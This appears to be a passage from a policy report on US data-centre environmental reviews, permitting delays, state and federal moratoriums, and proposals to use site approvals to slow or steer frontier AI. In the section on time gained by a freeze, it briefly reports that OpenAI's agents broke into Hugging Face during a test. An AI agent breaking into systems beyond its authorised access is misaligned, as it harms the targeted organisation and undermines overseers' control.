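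The new approach will also make the statistics harder to interpret. If agencies move simpler projects from full statements to shorter reviews, the council's series will cover mostly difficult projects. The median time to complete a full statement could then rise even if the average project waits less.

### How much of a data centre's schedule is assessment?

No study seems to have measured the time from application to approval for data centres, as the council does for impact statements. The disputed cases give some idea of the range. The Pine Island study took about six months, and Apple's project at Athenry spent 16 months with the county council and the national planning board. But these projects became well known because something went wrong, so their average wouldn't be typical of data centres in general.

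Data Center Watch, a tracker of opposition to data centres run by the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It put the combined total for the following three months alone at $98 billion. These early figures show that opposition was growing quickly, but they don't measure the delay that assessments cause. They count the full announced value of each project, so a $10 billion campus delayed by two months counts as much as one delayed by two years. They also include refusals to rezone land and projects that developers withdrew after protests, many of which involved no impact assessment. Nobody can calculate a rate from them without also counting the projects that went ahead smoothly.

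The cost of the study itself hardly matters to the developer of a large data centre. Bennon and Wilson report that the Department of Energy's full statements cost $5.8 million on average between 2003 and 2012, which is about 0.04 per cent of the price of the Port Washington campus. The assessment matters to the developer if it postpones the opening, and whether it does depends on how long the project's other steps take.

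The slowest part is often the power supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the developer of a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier. Data centres take power from the grid, so they go through different procedures, but they compete for the same lines and substations. Suppose a data centre developer applies for planning approval and a grid connection on the same day, and the tasks take the following illustrative times.

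| Task | Starts | Takes | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and approval | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 |
| Construction | Month 12 | 18 months | Month 30 |
| Grid connection | Month 0 | 48 months | Month 48 |

The building would stand ready for 18 months before it had any power, so the assessment could take 30 months instead of 12 without postponing the opening. If the assessment took 12 months, a lawsuit could stop work for 18 months without postponing the opening either. But if the suit succeeded and a new study took another year, the opening would be a year late.

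If the developer buys its own gas turbines and has them running by month 24, construction then finishes last, and each extra month of assessment delays the opening by a month. If the turbines took five years to arrive, the assessment could again take much longer without delaying the opening.

An assessment can also delay a project by delaying its order for transformers. Suppose they take 30 months to arrive and the developer's bank won't release the money to order them until the project is approved. If approval comes in month 12, the transformers arrive in month 42. A developer with its own turbines already running would be waiting for the transformers, and a shorter assessment would have let it receive them sooner. A developer that can afford to order them before approval avoids this delay but risks buying equipment for a site it can't use.

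Developers of 59 American data centres plan to generate their own power, which suggests that many of them expect a grid connection to take longer than any other step. As developers bypass the grid, assessments and lawsuits will more often determine when data centres open. Gas turbines can also lead to lawsuits, as at Southaven.

### Is review the main brake?

Reformers and defenders of NEPA agree on many of the numbers and disagree mostly about what the data leaves out. In a reply to Ruple and Race, for example, the Foundation for American Innovation calls their data "perfectly fine" and argues that the data supports reform.

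The reformers' best argument is that reviews make a project's timing uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster building, points out that there is no limit on the number of suits, that a suit can halt a project during construction, and that redoing a review can take several more years. A median doesn't capture this risk, because a lender has to consider the project that loses three years as well as the typical one. Reformers also argue that the law deters people from proposing some projects. Federal agencies completed 1,776 full statements in 1976, 577 in 1984, and between 120 and 167 a year in the period Bennon and Wilson studied. The law may have deterred some of the missing projects, but others probably went ahead under a shorter review, and the country may have needed fewer new dams and motorways. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed to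 the fall.

Defenders of assessments reply that projects are slow for other reasons. The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that reviews are "rarely the primary cause of delay" over the life of a project. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* cites earlier work that found renewable energy projects get through NEPA faster than the average project, and that much of their development time falls outside the formal review. Zapatka and Landau list finance, agency staffing, coordination between agencies and supply chains among the other causes, but they say they didn't test whether NEPA caused delays.

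Bennon and Wilson's 2022 follow-up supports the defenders to some extent. All 355 projects had finished their impact statements at least four years earlier, but only 47 per cent were operating. Another 24 per cent were under construction, 16 per cent were still in planning and developers had cancelled 14 per cent. Something other than writing the statement was holding many of them back. Lawsuits were part of the reason for some, since projects that opponents sued over were more likely to be cancelled, even after Bennon and Wilson allowed for project type. But a weak project may attract a lawsuit and also fail for unrelated reasons.

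The defenders' sample of renewable projects also leaves out those that gave up partway, because it includes only projects that completed the NEPA process. Time "outside the formal review" can include work that the review made necessary, such as a year of wildlife surveys before the agency publishes its first notice.

People disagree about how much delay assessments cause partly because they disagree about what counts as a cause. If a study sits untouched for a year because the agency has only one biologist, defenders of assessments will blame staffing, since a second biologist would have prevented the wait, while reformers will blame the review, since without it nobody would have needed a biologist. Both are correct, so it is more useful to ask whether the study's findings would justify the expense of hiring another biologist. Similar questions arise when a developer changes the plans partway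 through a review. If the change was made for a new customer, the reviewers only had to respond to it, but if it moved the building away from a wetland, the delay may have been worthwhile.

Better records would help separate these causes. Agencies must now report every missed NEPA deadline to Congress each year, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *2025 Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025) compiles their reports for the first two years of the new deadlines. If agencies explained each delay in the same terms, researchers could add up the months lost to staffing, redesign and litigation.

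Even perfect records of reviewed projects wouldn't show how long similar projects take without a review, which is the most important comparison. Comparisons between states can mislead. Bennon and Wilson found that developers were less likely to cancel federal projects in five states with demanding environmental laws, including California and New York. They suspect that sponsors there propose only projects with strong support, so the result doesn't show that demanding laws reduce cancellations.

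If a state requires an assessment only for data centres above a certain floor area, researchers could run a fairer test by comparing the opening dates of projects just above the threshold with those just below it. Developers would have a reason to shrink their plans to stay below the threshold, and the number who did so would indicate how burdensome they expect an assessment to be.

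## Using data-centre approvals to slow or steer AI

Most people in these disputes see delay as a drawback, but some of those who fear advanced AI see it as a benefit. Frontier training runs need data centres, so a government that can delay construction may be able to delay the models too. Others would rather steer AI than slow it, by approving a developer's site only if the developer accepts duties about the safety of its models.

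It is easier to put pressure on AI development through data centres than through training runs. Data centres take years to plan, need permits and are hard to hide, whereas no American authority has to approve a training run. American governments have tried both approaches since 2025, although the pauses that took effect were mainly about electricity, water and noise.

### Safety duties in a lease

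On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines such a data centre by its ability to produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its day, rather than by its power capacity. Applicants had to describe the training they planned and how they would secure the site.

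The government was acting as a landlord, so it could set terms without a new statute. A company that won a site would have had to meet security standards for everything on it, including model weights. It would also have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluated AI models, for joint research and evaluations on any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". The company would also have had to help with regular assessments of its models' implications for national security, buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, and pay for its own environmental review.

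The long list of verbs in the evaluation term matters because a developer can move a training run to another site. The agreement would still have covered a developer that did a tenth of a run at the federal site, or that only used the finished model there to answer users' questions.

But the two departments had to include these terms only as far as they judged them consistent with national security and the public interest. The evaluation term required tests but didn't specify what would happen if they showed that a model was dangerous. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead. Biden needed the terms to be attractive because he also wanted the order to speed up construction, with a target of full capacity by the end of 2027.

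President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, in a single sentence of the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified this by saying that Biden's order burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). That explains dropping the clean-power rules but not the security and evaluation terms. Trump's order also offers developers federal land, but doesn't require them to let the government evaluate models. Biden's terms were never really tested, because they lasted six months and the target for starting construction was January 2026.

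Pennsylvania has since imposed conditions on data centres too. Governor Josh Shapiro's order of August 2026 requires them to pay for their own energy infrastructure, obtain local approval before state permits, and meet binding environmental and transparency standards, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). These conditions deal with the building and its effects on neighbours and do not cover the AI models inside.

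### The bill to stop building

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes new laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

The bill defines an AI data centre in two ways. The first covers sites above 20 megawatts that can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cool their hardware with liquid, features that separate modern AI equipment from most ordinary servers. The second covers sites of any size that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. The bill treats connected sites under common ownership as one, so a developer couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a campus into smaller sites.

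The freeze has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, and that workers share in the economic gains. New data centres would also have to avoid raising consumers' bills or harming the climate, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of affected communities. A further clause bans exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

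Bernie Sanders argues for a moratorium on AI data centres because of the risk of catastrophe as well as electricity bills. The findings in his legislation quote Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors say they want to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

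The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version had nine cosponsors when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows it still in committee at the end of August. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

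### New York, Texas and the towns

States have gone further than Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said in May 2026 that she wasn't considering "a flat-out moratorium", then ordered one in July. Her order pauses state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* reports that the state had 30 applications pending, and that officials will use the time to write an environmental impact statement on the whole class of projects, covering energy demand, water use, noise and other issues.

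New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. It would impose a one-year pause on permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more, and require data centres to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide. She had not acted on the bill by 23 November (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026), and on 2 December it was still on its way to her desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

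In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centres on 3 August, until the grid operator and the utility commission had audited every project that wanted one. In September he also halted environmental permits for data centres. From the start, the state's environmental regulator kept approving some construction permits, and when campaigners noticed, it shut down its electronic filing system and asked for paper applications. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93 per cent of 465 projects had answered the audit's questions by early November. The regulator resumed issuing permits later that month, and the grid operator planned to report on the audit on 10 December.

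The restart may not last. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised one too.

| Measure | What it stops | Sites covered | When it ends | Position in early December 2026 |
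|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Building and upgrading | Above 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled racks; any size if used for AI "at scale" | When Congress passes the required laws | Not passed |
| New York order | State environmental permits | 50 MW and above | After up to a year | In force |
| New York bill | Permits | 20 MW and above | After a year | Awaiting the governor |
| Texas grid halt | New grid connections | Data centres seeking a connection | When the audit is complete | Findings due 10 December |
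| Texas permit halt | Environmental permits | The same projects | When the grid operator completes its review | Over since 16 November |
| Maine bill | Permits | Data centres | November 2027 | Vetoed |
| New Mexico plan | New projects | "Large-scale" sites | Perhaps after 18 months | Promise by the next governor |

Counts of local pauses vary. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities in March 2026. In July Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) gave at least 100, while The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gives more than 300. The larger figure includes permanent bans, which may explain part of the gap. These counts don't measure lost computing power, because a ban in a town where nobody planned to build has no effect on AI.

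Restricting data-centre approvals can make AI safer by slowing it only if several conditions hold. Fewer new sites must leave less computing power for frontier training runs, and less computing power must slow the development of dangerous capabilities. Someone must use the extra time well. Construction must not simply move elsewhere, and the political consequences must be tolerable.

### Computing power without new buildings

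A developer can't do a training run without the chips and the electricity to power them. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 200 megawatts for 100 days. A long enough national freeze on building data centres would limit how much larger runs could become.

Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that the local and state pauses of 2026 won't slow the national momentum of projects already under way. In September, five weeks after Governor Abbott halted grid connections in Texas, Oracle told investors that its builders had delivered six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene. The research group Epoch AI puts those six at 618 megawatts, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. Epoch estimates that the other two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause. Kern also observes that the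 projects going ahead in Texas tend to have their own power, which a halt to grid connections doesn't affect.

Size thresholds also leave gaps. A 49-megawatt data centre falls just below New York's limit, but it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's safety law starts to apply, in about 83 days at full power, on the assumptions used earlier for the example run. The federal bill would cover that site.

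Even a perfect freeze on new data centres would leave developers free to reallocate the chips they already have. Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts of data centres, uses a quarter for training and the rest to serve users, and would have doubled that capacity over the next year. Without a freeze, and with the same split, it would then have 500 megawatts for training and 1,500 for users. With a freeze, it could still have 500 megawatts for training by moving 250 away from users, who would be left with 500.

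That is the best objection to the premise, though it has limits. Users pay for the service, so a company that cuts it back loses revenue that funds training, and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The company also has only so much capacity to move from users to training. If it would have doubled its sites again in the second year, it would have had 1,000 megawatts for training, and to match that under a freeze it would have to stop serving users. A one-year pause might therefore do little to slow frontier training, while one that lasted several years could slow it a lot.

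A freeze would also favour whoever already owns data centres. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls the moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it aims to stop. This could happen if newcomers, unable to build, had to rent computing power from the companies that built first.

### How much slower the models would get

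Computing power isn't the only thing that improves AI, and researchers can go on finding better algorithms in existing buildings.

The effect of a freeze depends on how fast each source of effective computation grows. Suppose that more sites, better chips and better algorithms each double a developer's effective computation every year. Without a freeze, the developer gains three doublings a year, or one every four months. The table shows the effect of a one-year freeze, first if the developer keeps a quarter of its computing power for training, then if it raises that share to a half.

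| Rule for one year | Doublings, a quarter on training | Months behind | Doublings, a half on training | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new sites | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| No new sites or chips | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The growth rates are invented, and the table assumes that capabilities keep pace with effective computation, an assumption that isn't reliable for any particular skill. The table does show why the word "upgrading" in the federal bill matters. The bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, so it would probably stop a company from replacing old chips with better ones at an existing site, which lengthens the delay in the example from four months to eight. New York's order pauses permits, so a company can still replace its chips if it needs no new permit to do so.

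Several people who fear superintelligence have opposed the bill since Sanders announced it. They similarly guess that even a full year's freeze, which they consider very unlikely politically, might delay frontier capabilities by only a few months.

Their larger worry is that effective computation could jump when a freeze ends, because developers would have saved money and improved their algorithms, and chip makers might have kept producing. If doublings then took one month instead of four, a company that tests its model at every doubling would have a quarter of the time to study each result. Dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone could prepare for them, which the freeze was meant to prevent.

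Still, chips lose value quickly, so few companies would pay to store them during a freeze with no end date, and chip makers would probably cut production if their customers had nowhere to install them. Data centres also take a year or more to build, so most of the new computing power couldn't arrive at once. Ending the freeze gradually, by limiting how much each company could add in a year, would reduce the risk further, but the federal bill contains no such limit.

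### What would happen in the time gained

A delay of a few months could be valuable because it could give a developer time to test its containment and Congress time to write a law. One of the bill's critics concedes that a freeze of six to twelve months might slow AI just enough to leave the most important decisions to a better administration.

Sanders wants the time mainly for public debate and legislation. His bill suits that purpose better than an ordinary one-year pause, because it can't run out before Congress has acted. The laws it asks for would require federal approval before a company releases an AI product, but not before it trains a model or uses one internally. Models can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill's quarterly reports on each data centre would cover water, noise, wages, finances and cooling chemicals, but not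 the models inside.

The safety condition is also only one of many that must be met before the freeze ends. If Congress agreed on how to review AI products but not on how to share the wealth from them, the freeze would continue under its own terms. Congress could pass a law that lifted the freeze without meeting the conditions, and companies would lobby hard for one.

The bill would not require a laboratory to use the delay for safety work. A company that can't build data centres may tell its researchers to find better algorithms to get more out of the chips it has. It may also take chips away from safety research, which needs computing power too. By contrast, OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026 to strengthen particular safeguards.

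States are using their pauses to work on the effects of data centres rather than the risks of AI models. New York is studying power, water and noise, and Hochul wants data centres to bring their own electricity or pay extra for it. Her administration suggests that each should also give its community benefits worth $1 million per megawatt. Texas asked developers about tax incentives, electricity, water and effects on neighbourhoods. In New Mexico, legislators are drafting rules that would make data centres cover their own energy costs, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). This work is sensible if the concern is the site, but the pauses offer only delay to someone concerned about the models.

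Brookings argues that moratoriums succeed only if governments use them to gather data, make projects more transparent, and bring legislators, industry and residents together. Texas gathered data but then restarted permits without publishing what it had learned.

### Where the building would go instead

Data-centre projects can often move. Townsite moved its project from city land to federal land, and xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis site across the state line in Mississippi. A local pause may therefore fully succeed for nearby residents without reducing the total data-centre capacity that gets built. If the project moves to a place with weaker rules, the pause could even make things worse from an AI safety perspective.

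A national freeze solves this within the United States but not elsewhere. The federal bill addresses the gap with an export clause, which would require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require in the United States. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within such a country.

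The clause is a serious attempt to deal with the problem, and it is much stricter than it may seem. The required laws include government approval of AI products before release, measures to spread the economic gains, and conditions on subsidies and union labour. The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get official permission before releasing them. The clause would therefore cut off nearly every country at first, including allies.

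The ban would slow foreign construction as long as other countries depended on American hardware. It would not affect chips already installed abroad, and it would give every excluded government a strong reason to buy from China or develop its own chips. Brookings reports that opponents in Congress mainly fear a pause would hand the lead to China. Some safety advocates share this fear because, if powerful AI is coming anyway, they would rather it came from companies that employ alignment researchers, in a country with a free press. They also worry that pausing the leading developers would let everyone else catch up, including developers who publish their weights for anyone to download.

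The heads of the leading laboratories have set similar conditions. Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would also pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Elon Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, although his company xAI has kept building. These statements support an international agreement much more than a freeze in one country. They also commit the speakers to little, because the conditions may never be met.

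Critics of the bill who want superintelligence banned therefore propose a treaty, with international monitoring of the computing power in data centres, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Inspectors would check what data centres do instead of trying to stop them from being built.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would also regulate models directly, for example by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. A company couldn't avoid that rule by moving chips or building in another state, but someone would have to see what happens inside the company to enforce it. Anybody can see whether a data centre is under construction, which is the best reason to keep regulating sites as well.

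### Allies with different aims

The political case for working through data centres is that they are unpopular. In an August poll by Siena University, New York voters supported Hochul's pause by two to one. In Monterey Park, California, 88 per cent of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. When Representative Micaela Lara Cadena and her colleagues proposed a pause in New Mexico in July, other legislators called it "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor and a growing number of legislators supported one. Opposition also comes from the right. Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, has supported a moratorium in her state, South Carolina.

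Some people who fear AI catastrophe conclude that they should join the local opponents of data centres. One suggestion is to persuade a friendly county official to add a clause to a data-centre ban. The clause would forbid companies from supplying untested models in the county. The state would probably override it, but residents would have started to think about what an untested model is. A failed ballot measure could have the same effect on a larger scale.

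The critics think this would damage the cause of AI safety. Many of them don't believe the complaints about water and electricity. They fear that the public will come to see AI safety as a left-wing environmental campaign, and that every later proposal to regulate computing power will meet the hostility such campaigns attract. What happened to Biden's order gives them some support. The order combined security and evaluation duties with clean-power rules, and the White House discarded all of it as a matter of diversity and climate.

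The strength of public feeling is also uncertain. In a Quinnipiac University poll shortly before the election, only 2 per cent of likely New York voters named AI data centres as the most important issue in their vote for governor, compared with 22 per cent for the economy. But Heatmap reports that after the midterms Guardrails Alliance, a fundraising group allied with the Democratic Party, sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo urging them to campaign on holding AI and data centres to account.

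Industry has adapted. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports Hochul's order over the legislature's bill, and its president called the governor's position "pretty moderate". Companies can accept a one-year pause on the largest sites, particularly if it prevents something stricter. Lara Cadena has noticed a similar shift in New Mexico, where politicians who helped bring in Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, now support a moratorium. She suspects they joined to weaken the rules that follow. One of them, Nathan Small, says he changed his position after hearing constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water.

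Using a site's assessment to slow AI also raises a problem of candour. If a group sues over an aquifer but really objects to the AI models, no study of the aquifer will satisfy it, and it gains from every month the study takes. Unless the suit happens to improve the project, the suit is a delay tool in the sense used here. A moratorium is more honest because its supporters say openly that they want to stop building, and voters can judge their reason.

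The alliance is also vulnerable because most local opponents want cheaper electricity, enough water and quiet nights, all of which a developer can offer to pay for. Under Hochul's proposed rate, a 50-megawatt data centre would bring its community $50 million in benefits. If the neighbours accept, the opposition ends and construction starts, with no new rule about what the company may train there.

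## Rules that limit delay in data-centre reviews

A legislature that wants assessments to cause less delay can set deadlines, narrow what a study has to cover, restrict lawsuits, or offer a faster route to developers who meet higher standards. California offered a faster route for data centres in September 2026. Congress has concentrated on deadlines, scope and lawsuits, first in its 2023 amendments to NEPA and then in two larger bills.

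### The bills before Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development (SPEED) Act by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025. Eleven Democrats voted for it and one Republican voted against it, according to the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2025). A late amendment would let the executive branch keep delaying or cancelling offshore wind projects, as ENR's *House Passes NEPA Review Overhaul* (2025) reports. One member complained in the Congressional Record that letting a president choose who gets faster permits "significantly reduces certainty for investment in America". The bill then stalled in the Senate, and limits on lawsuits became a key topic of debate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Permitting reform stalled in the Senate*.

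Four senators, two from each party, unveiled their own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), on 30 September 2026 (Akin, *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026). The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. Senator Ron Wyden opposed it and sought a vote on banning data centres from public land, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*.

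According to *A sweeping permitting reform bill is headed to the House* (Treisman, 2026), BAAJA was awaiting a House vote on 26 November, and President Trump had said he would sign it. The bill will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. Energy and technology companies and some labour and environmental groups support it, while hundreds of climate, tribal, public health and civil rights groups oppose it.

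Neither bill would do much for a data centre on private land that needs no federal approval. But the pipelines and power lines that serve the site may need federal permits, so the bills could still affect when it opens.

### Deadlines and page limits

The 2023 amendments give an agency one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish a full impact statement. They also limit an assessment to 75 pages and a full statement to 150, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. Citations and appendices don't count. An agency can extend its deadline after consulting the applicant. If it misses the deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away.

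According to *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren 2025), the Council on Environmental Quality expected in 1981 that agencies would finish most environmental impact statements within 12 months. The council later found that they took 4.5 years on average, and that a quarter took more than six years. President Trump set a two-year target by executive order in 2017, President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and Congress added the two-year deadline to the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023.

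The two-year deadline has had no clear effect so far. Agencies finished no larger a share of their full statements within two years in 2024 than in 2022, before the deadline existed. Agencies can also meet the deadline without saving the developer any time. The two years start when the agency decides that it needs a full statement, announces one, or accepts a right-of-way application as complete, whichever comes first. An agency that wants a year of wildlife surveys can ask for them before then. Officials can similarly get around page limits by moving material into an appendix.

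Strong pressure to meet deadlines can lead officials to neglect environmental reviews, as in China. *Build AI in America*, a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on speeding up data-centre construction, describes national directives that cap the number of days Chinese cities may spend on permits. Construction permits there typically take three to six months. But Anthropic also writes that many officials skirt environmental reviews or neglect enforcement, partly because local governments depend on income from land and construction.

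BAAJA would keep the American deadlines and add deadlines for the permits that follow the study. Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) reports that federal agencies that took part in the review would have 90 days to decide on all outstanding approvals for the project, and other agencies would have 120 days.

The European Parliament's proposed 300-day cap would have saved about six months at Athenry, where Apple's application spent about 480 days with the county council and the planning board. It wouldn't have shortened the court case during which Apple abandoned the project.

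### Narrower studies and more deference

The Supreme Court narrowed what federal studies must cover in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, studied the line itself in detail. A federal appeals court held that the Board should also have fully analysed the extra drilling that the line would encourage and the pollution from refineries that would process the oil.

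All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that NEPA requires an agency to study the project in front of it, but not other projects separate in time or place. He also told judges to defer to agencies, and wrote that a flawed statement doesn't necessarily justify cancelling an approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one. The other three reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway over what others did with the oil.

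The ruling could remove a data centre's largest effect from the study. Suppose a federal agency approves the gigawatt campus described earlier, and a utility builds a gas plant 50 miles away to supply it. The plant would emit about 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but the agency could probably treat it as a separate project. If the developer put the same turbines on the campus, the agency would have to study them. Turbines on the campus do warrant closer study because they affect the neighbours' air, but the climate effect is the same in both places.

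The SPEED Act would go further. The Congressional Western Caucus, which supports the bill, says it would write into law a rule limiting reviews to "direct effects". The House Republican Policy Committee says it would also stop agencies from delaying a decision for research that won't be ready in time. That would prevent repeated requests for more surveys. But the dispute over Boston University's laboratory lasted so long partly because the government needed new modelling of how a contagious disease might spread. A strict rule might have forced it to rely on a study that outside experts had already rejected.

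*Seven County* also does not directly help data centres that are reviewed under state law. The Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute, so judges in California or Minnesota can continue to read their states' statutes more strictly.

### Time limits for suits, and who may sue

Opponents normally have six years to bring a NEPA claim. Both the SPEED Act and BAAJA would cut this to 150 days. Federal highway projects have had a 150-day limit since 2012. CEQA normally allows 30 days after an agency files notice of its decision, and challengers to an English planning decision have six weeks.

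A short limit mostly prevents late suits. That helps a lender, who would know after five months whether anyone had sued, instead of facing the risk of a suit through construction and beyond. A short limit does much less to stop determined opponents, who tend to sue early anyway. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy challenged the Pine Island study 30 days after the city approved it. Opponents also sued over 20 to 26 per cent of the highway projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample, although most of these projects would have had a filing limit of six months or less.

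BAAJA would also generally let people sue only over issues they had raised in sufficiently detailed comments. There is a good case for this, as Judge MacKinnon's complaint in the frost-bacteria dispute suggests, because an agency can fix a problem much more easily before it finishes the study.

But residents may lack the information or the chance to comment. At Pine Island, they learned that Google was behind the project five months after the city approved the study. At Townsite, officials reused an old study, so residents had no new draft to comment on. The SPEED Act's version seems to allow for the second case, because it applies where there was a comment period, according to Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House*. A rule of this kind may also make studies longer, because opponents would have to raise every objection they might later need, and officials would have to answer them all.

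A deadline for the court could save more time than a deadline for the challenger. The Western Caucus says the SPEED Act would require a final judgment within 180 days. In the earlier example, shortening a suit from 1.5 years to half a year reduces the expected delay from 1.51 years to 1 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.21 years. That saves almost four months, whereas halving the agency's chance of losing saves only about ten days.

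Even with faster court rulings, opponents with a good case could still win. But other litigants' cases would have to wait, and six months isn't long for a judge to master a study of several thousand pages.

### Leaving the approval in force

When a court finds a study inadequate, it can cancel the approval, or it can leave the approval in place while the agency fixes the study. Federal judges already do both, generally weighing how serious the fault is against the disruption of stopping the project.

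The SPEED Act would take away most of that choice. A court could only send the study back to be fixed within 180 days, and the approval would stay in force during that time. BAAJA would generally stop courts from cancelling approvals or halting work because of a NEPA violation.

In theory, this removes nearly all the delay that lawsuits cause. If developers could safely build throughout a suit and afterwards, the expected delay in the example would fall from 1.51 years to one year, the time the study takes. An opponent with a hopeless case could no longer demand money to drop the suit, because it would cost the developer little beyond legal fees.

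Opponents with a good case would lose the same leverage. If a rule like this had applied at Pine Island, Google could have started building in July 2026 and would have had much less reason to agree to a second review. The agency would still have to write a better study eventually, but by then the data centre might be half finished, which is the situation the court in Calvert Cliffs wanted to avoid. BAAJA would also make permits harder for later administrations to undo, as well as for courts. Wesley Furlong of the Native American Rights Fund told NPR that under the bill, once the government has permitted a project, "we are stuck with them forever", which overstates it a little, since other laws still apply.

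A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit. CEQA lets a court confine its order to the part of a project affected by a fault in the review, if the rest can go ahead separately. A judge who found only the noise study inadequate could let the developer lay foundations but not install the generators. That wouldn't help if the fault concerned the choice of site.

### One study for many sites

Data centres resemble each other, so an agency could study their common effects once, in a programmatic assessment, and add a short study for each site. The 2023 amendments encourage this by letting an agency rely on a programmatic assessment for five years without reviewing it again, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information. After five years, the agency has to check that the analysis is still valid.

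In a 2025 report, Anthropic proposed a programmatic review of AI data centres. It expected to need a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. It also expected construction to take 18 to 24 months, so it wanted the government to start the review before anyone had chosen a site. It suggested relying on earlier studies, such as the Navy's 2024 assessment of a data centre at its air station in Lemoore, California. Anthropic would benefit from faster approvals, and its other proposals include a narrow NEPA exemption for data centres on federal sites. Its case for the programmatic review is still reasonable, because the emissions of a standard diesel generator don't need a new analysis in every county.

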